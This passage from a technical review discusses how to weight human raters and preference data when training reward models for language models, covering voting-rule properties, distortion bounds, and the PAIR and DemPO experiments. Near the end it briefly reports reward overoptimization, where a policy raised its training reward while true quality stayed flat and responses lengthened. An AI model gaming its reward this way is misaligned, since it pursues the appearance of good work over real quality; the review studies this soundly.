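This difference also affects the policy. Under the usual training objective, the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{br}$, where $r$ is the score and $b$ is larger when the penalty for moving away from the starting model is weaker. If the two responses start out equally likely and $b$ is 5, the policy gives the detailed response 88% of the time with a score gap of 0.405 and 92% of the time with a gap of 0.490. Matching the country's adults instead of the users would lower the share to 69%, so in this example the choice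 of population matters more than the choice of rule.

The rule for combining preferences can also decide which response wins. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot for college applicants, most of whom come from high-income families. The applicants compare responses with and without information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. To put numbers on this, suppose that 20% of applicants have low incomes and choose the response with the grant information 99% of the time, while the other 80% choose it 35% of the time. That response is then chosen 47.8% of the time overall, so ordinary training scores it slightly lower than the alternative. Averaging the two groups' score gaps, weighted by group size, instead puts it ahead by 0.42.

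That average is attractive if a group's gap measures how much its members care, but the gap may only measure how much they disagree with one another. Suppose the younger users in the running example are two equal groups, one that prefers detail 95% of the time and one that prefers it 65% of the time. Together they still prefer it 80% of the time, and the population share is still 0.60, but averaging over the three groups gives a gap of 0.69 instead of 0.49. Dividing the groups further eventually isolates individuals who always make the same choice, and their gaps are infinite. The weighted share doesn't depend on how the developer divides people up, which is a strong practical argument for using it.

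### The voting rule inside ordinary training

When a prompt has more than two responses, combining choices becomes a kind of election. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved which voting rule ordinary preference learning follows if something that affects people's choices, such as who they are, is hidden from the reward model. The learned scores rank the responses by their Borda count, named after an eighteenth-century French mathematician. A response's Borda count is the probability that a random person prefers it to a random alternative:

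$$B(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[P(y \succ z)\big]$$

Here $D$ is the distribution of responses that raters see, and $P(y \succ z)$ is the share of the population that prefers $y$ to $z$.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. If each response has its own adjustable score, the loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to every score is zero, which requires

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[\sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big)\big] = B(y).$$

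The left-hand side is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. Rater weights can make each $P(y \succ z)$ match its value in the reference population, but the scores will still rank responses by Borda count.

The proof assumes unlimited data and a separate score for each response. A real network shares parameters between responses, which can produce stranger results. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem that if scores are a linear function of fixed features, training can rank one response above another that every rater prefers.

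A Borda count depends on where a response falls in each person's own ranking, so very strong likes and dislikes count for less than they would in an average of utilities, which tends to favor compromises. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a third of people strongly favor long summaries, a third strongly favor short ones and a third slightly favor medium ones. Long and short summaries each have an average utility of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium ones. But medium summaries win 50.3% of their comparisons with either alternative, so they have the highest Borda count. A bland summary that nobody loves is a poor result, but on a contentious political question, a developer may want a response that few people strongly object to.

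Borda counts also give raters a reason to exaggerate. Raters can help their favorite response by voting against its closest rival whenever the rival appears, even when they prefer the rival to the alternative shown. A rater with a weight of 5 who does this has five times the influence of one with a weight of 1.

### Which pairs people compare

Because the Borda count depends on $D$, the winner can depend on which responses the developer shows, even with unlimited data and perfectly weighted raters. Shirali and colleagues give an example in which half the population assigns three responses utilities of 6, 1 and 4, and the other half assigns them 3, 9 and 4. Response 2 has the highest average utility, 5, and narrowly beats response 1 when people compare the two. But response 1 beats response 3 57.5% of the time, while response 2 does so only 52.0% of the time. Response 2 gets the highest score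 if response 3 makes up 2% of the responses shown, but response 1 does if that share is 4%.

Shirali and colleagues examined how often this could matter, using 1,519 questions from 19 Pew surveys. They inferred each political group's utilities from its answers, then tested whether showing some answer options more often than others could change the Borda ranking. It could for 306 questions (20%), and the top answer changed for 136 of those. In half of the 306 cases, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough to change the ranking. The 20% is only a rough guide to preference data, because the study used survey answers rather than chatbot responses and the utilities come from a model.

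So a reward model trained on the preferences of perfectly representative people can still reflect an arbitrary choice of responses. Near-copies can also influence the model, because when ten versions of one answer are generated, the other answers are compared with it more often. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) raise the same concern about Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models with the same Bradley-Terry method and shows new and highly ranked models more often.

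### How far the result can fall short of average welfare

Gölz and colleagues also measured how much average utility a method can lose, which social choice theorists call distortion. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy the method produces. They scaled each person's utilities to lie between 0 and 1 and assumed that a person chooses $x$ over $y$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(x)-u(y)))$. For example, $\beta$ is log 99, or about 4.60, if people choose a response they value at 0 over one they value at 1 only 1% of the time.

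When each person provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

which is 2.34 for this $\beta$. Suppose 19% of people value response A at 1 and every other response at 0, while the other 81% value A at 0 and everything else at 0.1. The minority chooses A over any rival 99% of the time and the majority chooses it 39% of the time, which works out to half of all comparisons. The other responses also tie with one another. Every comparison is therefore a coin toss, and nothing in the data singles out A, although its average utility is 0.19 and that of every other response is 0.08. The comparisons in this argument come from a perfectly representative sample of unlimited size, so no survey weights could improve the result.

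Ordinary training can do worse. If nothing limits how far the policy can move from the starting model, its distortion is at most the square of the expression above, or about 5.5. If the policy has to stay close to the starting model, as it does in practice, the worst-case distortion grows exponentially with $\beta$. In the example Gölz and colleagues use to prove this, nearly all comparisons involve a response that the policy can almost never produce. The scores fit those comparisons well but are wrong about the two responses the policy has to choose between. If the developer doesn't draw the two responses in a pair independently of each other, the distortion has no upper limit.

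Gölz and colleagues built these cases to establish the limits, and a typical loss could be much smaller. Developers could also reduce it by using more of the information raters provide. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under certain conditions, two comparisons from each person are enough to recover the population's distribution of preferences. Most raters already supply dozens, but the standard loss function treats each choice as if it came from a different person.

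### Alternatives to proportional weights

Proportional weights give every member of the reference population an equal say. Other rules protect groups that would otherwise lose out, or avoid reducing preferences to a single score. The table applies several of these rules to the running example, with two age groups of equal size.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Proportional weights, ordinary loss | Detailed response scores 0.405 higher |
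| Average of the age groups' gaps | Detailed response scores 0.490 higher |
| Lowest worst-group loss | Equal scores |
| Separate models | Detailed response scores 1.386 higher for younger users and 0.405 lower for older users |
| Maximal lottery | Detailed response every time |
| Robust lottery | Detailed response 75% of the time |

**Weighting toward the worst-served group.** In 2024, Ramesh and colleagues proposed minimizing the largest of the groups' training losses instead of their average. This is still a form of weighting:

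$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta \max_{\alpha}\sum_g \alpha_g L_g(\theta),$$

where $L_g$ is the loss for group $g$ and the weights $\alpha_g$ are at least zero and add up to one. The weights depend on how badly the model fits each group, so they need no census. The case for the rule is that a small group with unusual preferences can't be outvoted.

In the running example, the two groups' losses are equal when the predicted probability is 0.5, and raising or lowering it increases one group's loss. The older group therefore gets three quarters of the weight, which reduces the pool's effective size to 51, and the model learns no preference between the responses. The model also learns no preference on any other single pair where the two groups' majorities favor different responses, whatever the size of those majorities.

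A group's loss may be high only because its members disagree, not because the group is badly served. If 90% of younger people and 60% of older people preferred the detailed response, the rule would fit the older group's 60% exactly and give the younger group no weight, because the older group's choices are harder to predict.

Maximizing the worst-off group's score instead of minimizing its loss has a different problem. Comparisons determine each group's scores only up to an added constant, so adding ten to all of one group's scores changes no prediction but can change which group looks worst off. Shirali and colleagues proved that, under weak conditions, only weighted averages of the groups' scores avoid this kind of ambiguity. They consider equal weight per person the natural choice but accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more.

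Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a cautious rule that needs no group labels. Their reward model predicts a range of scores for each response, and the developer uses a value near the bottom of the range. They trained it on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without labels showing which. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers from a chatbot, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time, compared with 13% for the cautious version. Accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. But the rule penalizes any response that divides people, including one that a minority badly needs, such as the information about the Pell Grant.

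**Separate models.** If half of all users value only one response and the other half value only another, a policy that treats everyone alike can satisfy at most half of them on average, while a policy that knows each user's group can satisfy them all. But people belong to many groups at once, and ten overlapping groups can produce 1,024 combinations, most with very little data. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train a single policy that takes a user's group memberships as input and has a distortion guarantee for every group at once. When they used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, the average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method that ignored groups.

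The data needed still grows as groups get smaller. For the same guarantee, a group that makes up 2% of users requires about 25 times as many comparisons overall as one that makes up half. The system also has to know who its users are, which some users will not want. And the benefit may be small, since Kirk and colleagues found that adapting a model to each person's past ratings worked barely better than using pooled ratings. Shirali and colleagues add that a common standard is sometimes better than a personal one, for example on questions of truth or safety.

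A developer who needs a single policy can still train a reward model for each group and average the models' scores, weighting each by its group's share of the population. This gives the gap of 0.490 but requires training and storing several models. It also brings back the problem of how finely to divide people.

**Maximal lotteries.** Majorities can be circular. Most people may prefer response A to B, B to C and C to A, even if each person is consistent, and no set of scores can represent that. A maximal lottery chooses responses at random, with probabilities such that no other way of choosing would win more than half of its comparisons against it. If $M_{yz}$ is the share of people who prefer $y$ to $z$ minus the share who prefer $z$ to $y$, the probabilities $p$ must satisfy

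$$\sum_{y,z} p_y\, M_{yz}\, q_z \ge 0 \quad \text{for every alternative set of probabilities } q.$$

Gölz and colleagues proved that this rule achieves the best possible distortion, 2.34 in the example above, no matter how the developer chooses the pairs. This remains true when the policy has to stay close to the starting model. Exact copies of a response don't affect the result, although Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can.

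The drawback is that the lottery always chooses a response that beats all the others, even narrowly, so the 40% of users who prefer the brief response never get it. The result can also be extremely sensitive to the weights. *Robust AI Evaluation Through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three language models and two groups of users. Both groups prefer model 1 to model 2 and model 2 to model 3, but English speakers prefer model 1 to model 3, while Spanish speakers prefer model 3 to model 1. Every margin is 80% to 20%. If English speakers have 51% of the weight, the lottery always chooses model 1, but if they have 49%, it chooses model 1 about half the time and model 3 almost all the rest. Errors in population totals are often larger than this two-point shift, which would barely change a proportional average.

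Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose robust lotteries, which maximize the win rate in the worst-served group. On votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), they grouped users by the language of their prompts. The maximal lottery always chose Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust lottery divided its choices among four models and had a higher win rate in the group where it did worst. In the running example, the robust lottery gives the detailed response 75% of the time. Its lowest win rate in either age group, against any fixed response, is 42.5%, compared with 40% for always giving the detailed response. The calculation doesn't use population shares, so errors in the totals can't affect it, but each group's preferences still come from the members who volunteered to be raters.

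## Experiments that reweight raters

Two research teams have trained language models on data reweighted to correct the mix of raters. One team simulated its raters, so it knew what the population thought. The other used real raters and judged the results against principles that a sample of Americans had voted on. Neither trained a reward model, but both used population weights to train a neural network, which is the step that survey theory leaves most uncertain.

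### Copying labels to correct the mix

*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested the proposal that Eckman, Plank and Kreuter had made a year earlier. Its method, population-aligned instance replication (PAIR), multiplies ordinary post-stratification weights by a single constant, rounds them to whole numbers, and includes each label that many times in the training data. Copying a label has about the same effect as weighting it, so a developer can use the method without changing the loss function.

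Rounding makes the correction inexact. In the pool of 100 raters, the age weights are 0.714 and 1.667. Multiplying them by 1.4 gives 1 and 2.33, which round to 1 and 2. Older raters then supply 60 of 130 labels, and the share preferring the detailed response is 0.615 instead of 0.60. Multiplying the original weights by 4.2 gives exactly 3 and 7, but the dataset grows from 100 labels to 420.

The experiment began with 3,000 tweets, each of which 15 people had judged for offensive language and for hate speech. From 12 of the judgments on each tweet, the researchers calculated $p_i$, the share of people who called tweet $i$ offensive. They then imagined a population made up equally of two types of people, with type A less likely to see offense and type B more likely:

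$$p_i^A = \max(p_i - \beta,\, 0), \qquad p_i^B = \min(p_i + \beta,\, 1)$$

They used these probabilities to simulate labels for six values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.30, and built four training sets for each value. The last column of the table follows from the mix of types when $\beta$ is 0.30, for tweets whose probabilities are not clipped at 0 or 1.

| Training set | Type A labels per tweet | Type B labels per tweet | Error in the offensive share |
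|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| First unbalanced set | 6 | 3 | −0.10 |
| Second unbalanced set | 9 | 3 | −0.15 |
| Adjusted with PAIR | 6 | 3, each used twice | 0 |

The researchers trained RoBERTa, a 2019 language model often used to classify text, on each set for five passes with five random seeds. They tested the models on 500 other tweets. Their main measure was the gap between the average predicted probability for the test tweets and the average share of people who found them offensive. For models trained on the unbalanced sets, this gap grew with $\beta$. For models trained on the adjusted set, it stayed close throughout to the gap for models trained on the representative set. So PAIR restored probability calibration, at least for the tweets as a whole.

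The F1 score, which combines the share of flagged tweets that are offensive with the share of offensive tweets that the model flags, hardly differed between the four sets. This is unsurprising because, when $\beta$ is 0.30, the first unbalanced set lowers a tweet's share by 0.10, which changes the yes-or-no verdict only for tweets with a true share between 0.5 and 0.6. Only about 9% of the tweets had shares between 0.4 and 0.6. Similarly, a developer who checks only how often a reward model picks the preferred response could miss an error in its score gaps.

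In the main measure, errors on different tweets can cancel. An earlier version of the paper described an error calculated tweet by tweet but reported the error in the overall average, a mistake that Narjes Tahaei found. The corrected version adds the tweet-by-tweet errors in an appendix, and these follow the pattern of the F1 scores much more closely than that of the overall average. PAIR therefore corrected the network's average prediction, but there is little evidence that it improved predictions for individual tweets, which matters here because a reward model has to get individual pairs right.

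The results for hate speech were unstable, and PAIR didn't help. Eckman and colleagues attribute this to how rarely people called a tweet hateful. The way they simulated the labels may also have contributed. If none of the 12 people called a tweet hateful and $\beta$ is 0.20, type A people never call it hateful and type B people do so 20% of the time, so the true share in the simulated population is 0.10. But the error formula uses the original share of zero. A model trained on the first unbalanced set would learn a share of 0.067 and look more accurate than one trained on representative labels. For $\beta$ between 0.10 and 0.20, the representative set did have the largest error of the four. This mismatch doesn't explain why the adjusted set also had a smaller error than the representative set, but chance may have played a part because the researchers drew each dataset only once.

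They also repeated the experiment using only tweets with shares between 0.4 and 0.6, where the limits have no effect. On the 360 such tweets for hate speech, the adjusted and representative sets performed similarly, and both seemed to do better than the unbalanced ones.

This simulation meets nearly every condition that weighting requires. Raters differ systematically only by type, and the developer knows everyone's type, so selection is ignorable by construction. Both types label every tweet in the same proportions, so one weight per type is right for every tweet. Each tweet has at least nine labels, so the network can't fit them all, and the weights don't lose their effect as they can when each item has a single label. The experiment is a good check that a network's average prediction follows the weighted mix under these conditions. Real preference data usually violate several of these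 conditions, and real raters' recorded traits explain far less of what they choose.

### Drawing a panel by lottery

Sana and colleagues used real raters. Their method, Democratic Preference Optimization (DemPO), borrows from citizens' assemblies, whose organizers draw members from a pool of volunteers by lottery while making sure that every possible panel meets demographic quotas. (A later version of the paper has the title *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*.)

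The raters came from PRISM, for which Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people in 75 countries through Prolific, including samples of 300 people each in the US and the UK matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Sana and colleagues chose American adults as their reference population and set quotas on seven traits: age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment, marital status and religion. Most targets came from the census bureau's American Community Survey, but those for religion came from a Pew survey because the census doesn't cover it. Each category's share of the panel had to be within 10% of its target, so a target of 50% allowed a share from 45% to 55%. The largest panel that could meet all the quotas had 145 members.

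Many different panels of 145 raters meet the quotas. The lottery gives each panel a probability of being chosen. The LEXIMIN algorithm sets these probabilities to make the lowest selection chance of any rater as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. Raters with identical traits get identical chances.

A developer can use this lottery in two ways. One is to draw a single panel and train only on its members' choices. The other is to keep everyone's choices and weight each rater by the probability of being on the panel. These probabilities turn out to be approximate calibration weights. Let $\pi_i$ be rater $i$'s probability of selection, let $x_i$ be 1 if the rater belongs to a certain category and 0 otherwise, and let $p$ be that category's target share. If the quotas are exact, every panel $S$ of $k$ people contains $kp$ people from the category. Averaging over the lottery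 gives

$$\sum_i \pi_i\, x_i \;=\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i\in S} x_i\Big] \;=\; kp.$$

This is the calibration equation, with $\pi_i$ as the weight and the known total scaled down to a panel of $k$ people. Since the real quotas have a tolerance of 10%, the weighted shares are within 10% of their targets. The argument holds for any lottery over panels that meet the quotas, not just LEXIMIN.

The same step connects the two ways of training. If $L_i$ is the average loss on rater $i$'s preference pairs, then

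$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in S} L_i\Big] \;=\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_i \pi_i L_i.$$

The left side is the panel's training loss averaged over all panels the lottery could produce, and the right side is the weighted loss for the whole pool.

In the running example, suppose each panel of 20 has ten people from each age group. A younger rater's chance of selection is then 10/70 = 0.143, and an older rater's is 10/30 = 0.333. Multiplying these chances by five gives the earlier age weights, 0.714 and 1.667.

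DemPO weights raters by their probability of selection, whereas Horvitz and Thompson weighted by its inverse, because the two probabilities describe different draws. In a survey, $\pi_i$ is the chance of being drawn from the population into the sample, so people with low chances are underrepresented and need more weight. In DemPO, $\pi_i$ is the chance of being drawn from an unbalanced pool onto a balanced panel, so raters from scarce groups have high chances, and weighting by $\pi_i$ gives them more weight. Weighting the 100 raters by the inverse would give younger raters 84% of the total weight and raise the share preferring detail to 0.74, further from the truth than the raw 0.68. The inverse would be correct for a developer who had only the panel and wanted to estimate what the original pool preferred.

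The lottery also doesn't account for how raters entered the pool. Sana and colleagues know each rater's chance of being selected from the pool for the panel, but nobody knows an American's chance of signing up with Prolific and joining PRISM. The weights therefore still depend on the assumption that selection into the pool is ignorable.

With more than one trait, the lottery's weights differ from raked ones. Suppose the panels of 20 must also include eight graduates, to match the population share of 40%. The lottery that maximizes the smallest chance of selection then always picks six younger graduates, four younger non-graduates, two older graduates and eight older non-graduates. Dividing by the number of raters in each group and scaling the weights to add up to 100 gives:

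| Weight per rater | Younger, degree | Younger, no degree | Older, degree | Older, no degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raking | 0.52 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 2.23 |
| Lottery | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 2.67 |

Both rows match both margins. The lottery raises the smallest weight but reduces the effective sample size to 67, compared with 75 for raking. Like raking, the lottery gives a correct answer when the average answer is linear in the traits. Raking also works when participation is log-linear, but the lottery's weights lack the exponential form this requires.

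The difference affects the estimate when preferences depend on a combination of traits. In the earlier example, support for the detailed response was 80% in three of the groups and zero among older people without a degree. If age and education are unrelated in the population, the true share is 56%. Raking gave 53%, and the lottery's weights give 48%. Raking is therefore the more natural choice for a developer who only wants weights. The lottery is useful for someone who wants to convene a panel and treat the volunteers fairly.

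### One panel against the reweighted pool

Sana and colleagues trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters that had not been instruction-tuned. They used direct preference optimization, which doesn't train a separate reward model. Its loss has the same logistic form as the Bradley-Terry loss, but a response's score is a multiple of the logarithm of the ratio of its probability after training to its probability before. Weights enter this loss the same way they enter a reward model's, but the experiment can't show how they would affect a reward model's scores on new responses.

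The test used 75 principles for AI behavior from an earlier project in which about 1,000 Americans, broadly representative by age, gender, income and region, proposed and voted on rules. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle. It then ranked five models' answers to each question five times, in random order, producing 15,000 rankings. The score in the table is the average number of rival answers, out of four, that a model's answer beat. Every trained model received 3,538 updates, which determined the number of passes.

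| Training data | Raters | Pairs | Passes | Score, 1B | Score, 3B | Score, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One panel from the lottery | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 2.33 | 2.39 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2.17 | 2.15 | 2.12 |
| Whole pool, reweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.88 | 1.88 | 2.01 |
| Whole pool, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | none | none | 0 | 1.78 | 1.74 | 1.49 |

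In direct comparisons at the largest size, the reweighted model beat the unweighted one 52.0% of the time (95% interval: 50.6% to 53.4%). The model trained on the single panel beat the unweighted one 61.8% of the time.

The first result is the closest thing so far to a test of calibration weights on real preference data. The effect is tiny and may not come from the demographic weights. In the reweighted version, Sana and colleagues also divided each rater's loss by the number of pairs that rater had judged, which they didn't do in the unweighted version. They didn't train a model with that division and no demographic weights, which would have separated the effects of the two changes. Their intervals also reflect only the choice of questions and the judge's inconsistency, not the variation between training runs, which could easily be two percentage points. Answer length could also matter,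 since GPT-5.2 preferred the longer of two answers 53.7% of the time. Sana and colleagues consider this preference too mild to explain the main ranking, which is reasonable for a win rate of 61.8% but much less so for 52.0%.

The second result is more puzzling. The reweighted loss equals the panel's loss averaged over all possible panels, and it uses ten times as much data. Sana and colleagues say its updates are less noisy. If the models improve because the population is better represented, the reweighted pool should do about as well as a typical panel, or slightly better.

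One likely reason it didn't is repetition. With equal numbers of updates, the panel's model trained on each pair about 20 times, and the whole-pool models trained on each pair twice. The ranking of the five models exactly follows the number of passes. These models started without any instruction training, so repeated training on a small set of conversations may have taught them to answer in a style that GPT-5.2 ranked highly, regardless of who the raters were. In contrast, Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models were most accurate on new PRISM data after a single pass, but GPT-5.2's rankings don't measure how well a model predicts new raters' choices.

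Sana and colleagues checked a related possibility, that the models trained on smaller datasets had changed more. The panel's training had moved the parameters by 0.275% of their original size, compared with 0.240% for the unweighted pool. They retrained the panel's model with 2,200 updates and the US sample's with 2,100, which made the changes similar in size, and the ranking stayed the same. The panel's score at the largest size fell only from 2.46 to 2.44, so the size of the change cannot be the whole explanation. However, 2,200 updates are more than 12 passes over the panel's data, and 2,100 are about seven over the US sample's, so the ranking still matched the number of passes. The obvious control is a model trained on 145 raters chosen without quotas, with the same number of updates. If it also beat the reweighted pool, the quotas would not be the cause.

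Chance could also explain the result, because the researchers drew only one panel. The standard error of a share estimated from 145 people is about four percentage points, and the raters' individual habits add to the differences between panels. Another panel from the same lottery might have produced a much worse model. The ranking was the same at three model sizes, but this is weak confirmation because the three models apparently learned from the same panel and were tested on the same questions by the same judge.

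It's also doubtful that the panel won by representing Americans. Only 56 of its 145 members were in the US, and another 27 were in the UK. The quotas matched American totals for traits such as religion and education, but people from any country could fill them. PRISM's US sample should have had the advantage on a test written by Americans, but its model lost to the panel's 57.6% of the time. The US sample matched fewer traits, though, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

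The weights may also have had less than their full effect in the reweighted version, because Sana and colleagues divided each batch's loss by the batch's total weight. In a batch of one pair, the weight would cancel out. The number of updates implies about 33 pairs per batch. If the division covers all of them, a pair with ten times the weight of the others gets about eight times its unweighted influence, and smaller batches would weaken the weights more. A panel avoids this problem because it changes which raters are in the data. For the same reason, its effect wouldn't fade over long training as the effect of weights can, though two passes are probably too few for much fading.

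Sana and colleagues attribute the panel's win over the US sample to two features of LEXIMIN. It keeps raters with rare combinations of traits from having almost no chance of selection, and it treats raters with the same traits alike, which could limit the influence of unusual individuals. They leave testing these ideas to future work. Neither feature can explain why the panel beat the reweighted pool, because the weights come from the same lottery and have both features. They also conclude that developers should enforce representation when they collect preferences instead of correcting the data afterward. The experiment doesn't compare those two policies, because the researchers drew the panel from existing PRISM data.

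### Related studies and the missing experiment

Reweighting of this kind remains rare. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) say in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a course for survey researchers, that machine-learning researchers typically don't correct unrepresentative samples, and the example they present is still PAIR. One reason they give is that a typical labeling project has about three people judge each of thousands of items, and three people can't represent a population. This objection is strong for any single item but weaker for a whole dataset if the developer assigns items to raters at random, because the errors from having only three raters per item then largely average out across similar items.

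Several recent studies come close to the missing experiment but leave out an essential part. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) trains reward models with a weighted loss on choices from minority groups. But the weights come from a second reward model trained on a global population, and a choice gets less weight when the global model scores the response the minority rater rejected far above the one they chose. This reduces the influence of some of the choices that most distinguish the group, whereas population weights would give an underrepresented group's choices more influence.

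*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) compares models trained on feedback from one demographic group at a time. Across seven model architectures, training on women's feedback instead of men's lowered a toxicity score by 0.035. Since that is a change from no women to all women, moving women from 30% to 50% of the weight would lower the score by only 0.007 if the effect is proportional to the mix. With differences of this size, we should expect reweighting to have a small benefit, like the one Sana and colleagues found.

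Other researchers have changed who is in the data instead. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced the Community Alignment dataset, which includes subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity for each of its five countries. The researchers avoid calling these subsets representative because the subsets match fewer traits than the team's separate, nationally representative survey of preferences.

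Some real rater pools differ enough from the population to make a good test of reweighting. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares the raters in DICES, a collection of safety judgments about chatbot conversations, with census figures. About 65% of the raters have a college degree, compared with 38% of the population, and 25% are white, compared with about 60%. The study uses these differences to simulate shifts in the mix of raters, but it corrects estimates and doesn't train a model on weighted data.

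None of these studies trained a reward model on real raters' choices with raked weights and then tested it on a representative sample of new people. PAIR used simulated raters, and DemPO used a language model as the judge. Neither study measured whether weighting brought predicted preferences closer to those of people outside the rater pool, or trained a policy against a reweighted reward model.

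The measured benefit of reweighting can depend on the test sample. In the diabetes example from Oh and colleagues, the models trained with and without survey weights both scored 78.2% on the unweighted test sample. The weighted model did better, by two points, only when the researchers weighted the test data to the population. A developer who tests a reweighted reward model on more raters from the same unrepresentative pool could likewise find no benefit, or even a loss, even if the weights had made the model more accurate for the population.

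PRISM contains enough data for a first attempt. A researcher could set aside its US sample and train reward models on everyone else, some with equal weight per rater and some with weights raked to American totals. All the models would train for the same number of passes, with several random seeds. The researcher would then compare the models' predictions with the US sample's choices, for example on how often people choose the longer response. The 230 usable raters in that sample judged about 41 pairs each. If choices by the same rater have a correlation of 0.05, as assumed earlier, the margin of error for the sample's rate is about 1.7 percentage points.

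That is precise enough to detect the eight-point correction in the running example. If the age groups' preferences differed by only 10 points instead of 40, the correction would be two points, and the test could barely detect it. The US sample is also limited to people who signed up with Prolific, so agreement with their choices would show only that the weights had corrected for recorded traits. To find out whether people who never sign up for such work have different preferences, the researcher would have to recruit a random sample of the public to judge the same pairs.

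## Reweighting responses as the trained model changes

Survey theory treats the population as fixed, but training a policy against a reward model changes the population of responses the reward model has to score. Raters compare responses from the starting policy. As training raises the policy's scores, its responses may become very different from the ones raters saw.

The best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{br}$, where $r$ is the response's score and $b$ is one over the penalty's strength. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that an error of $\Delta r$ in the score gap between two responses therefore multiplies the odds between them by $e^{b\Delta r}$. In the running example, the unweighted pool overstates the detailed response's lead by 0.35 points. With $b = 5$, that error multiplies the odds of a detailed response by 5.7, so the policy gives it 98% of the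 time instead of 88%.

The policy can then keep gaining reward without getting better, which researchers call overoptimization. *Better Call Reward* (2026) documents a case in legal reasoning where the training reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. Responses grew by 87 words on average and clustered at the length limit. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the field, the gap between the two rewards grows predictably as optimization gets stronger.

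### A ratio of known probabilities

Importance weights seem well suited to this problem. Let $P_0(y\mid x)$ be the starting policy's probability of giving response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $P_t(y\mid x)$ the current policy's. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the importance weight of a preference pair as

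$$w(x,y_w,y_l) = \frac{P_t(y_w\mid x)\,P_t(y_l\mid x)}{P_0(y_w\mid x)\,P_0(y_l\mid x)}.$$

The probability of the prompt and the probability that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ cancel out if the prompts and the people stay the same.

Suppose the starting policy gives detailed and brief responses equally often, and the current policy gives detailed ones 88% of the time. A pair of two detailed responses gets a weight of (0.88/0.5)² = 3.1, a mixed pair gets 0.42, and a pair of two brief ones gets 0.06. Retraining with these weights focuses the reward model on distinguishing good detailed responses from bad ones, which is mostly what training the current policy requires. The weights reduce the effective sample size to 40% of the number of pairs.

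A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns each a probability, so a developer can compute the probability of a whole response exactly instead of estimating it. This makes $P_0$ the closest thing in preference data to an inclusion probability, and the weight the closest match to a design weight. The starting policy generated the rated responses by a known random process, whereas nobody knows how likely a given person was to become a rater.

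The weight's denominator, the probability of a response under the model that wrote it, matters as much as the denominator does in a survey. Weighted Preference Optimization, a 2024 method by Zhou and colleagues, omits it and weights pairs by the current policy's probabilities alone. Ackermann and colleagues show that this is correct only if the starting policy was equally likely to give every possible response. Computing the denominator requires access to the model that wrote the rated responses, which excludes data from commercial models whose probabilities aren't available.

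### Overlap in name only

A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small changes compound. If the current policy makes every token 5% more probable, a response of 100 tokens becomes 131 times as probable, and a pair of such responses gets a weight of about 17,000. If every token is 5% less probable, the pair's weight is about 0.000035.

A few pairs can then have nearly all the weight. If the logarithms of the weights are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, the effective sample size is about $e^{-s^2}$ times the actual one. With $s = 3$, the 278,496 pairs that Ackermann and colleagues used to train a reward model would have an effective sample size of about 34.

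The overlap condition holds formally, because a language model gives every possible response a probability above zero, but this means little in practice. The standard measure of how far a policy has moved is its KL divergence from the starting policy, the average of $\log(P_t/P_0)$ over the current policy's responses. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, compare policies at divergences of up to 200 and beyond. At a divergence of only 50, a typical response from the current policy is about 5 × 10²¹ times as probable under that policy as under the starting one. A draw from the starting policy has at most a 1 in 5 × 10²¹ chance of producing any response with a ratio that large, so no set of rated responses will contain one.

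Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, show what this does to an ordinary reward model, trained without weights. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the error in the current policy's average score is at most

$$C\,\sqrt{\text{mean squared error on the training distribution}}, \qquad C^2 = \mathbb{E}_{0}\left[w_1^2\right],$$

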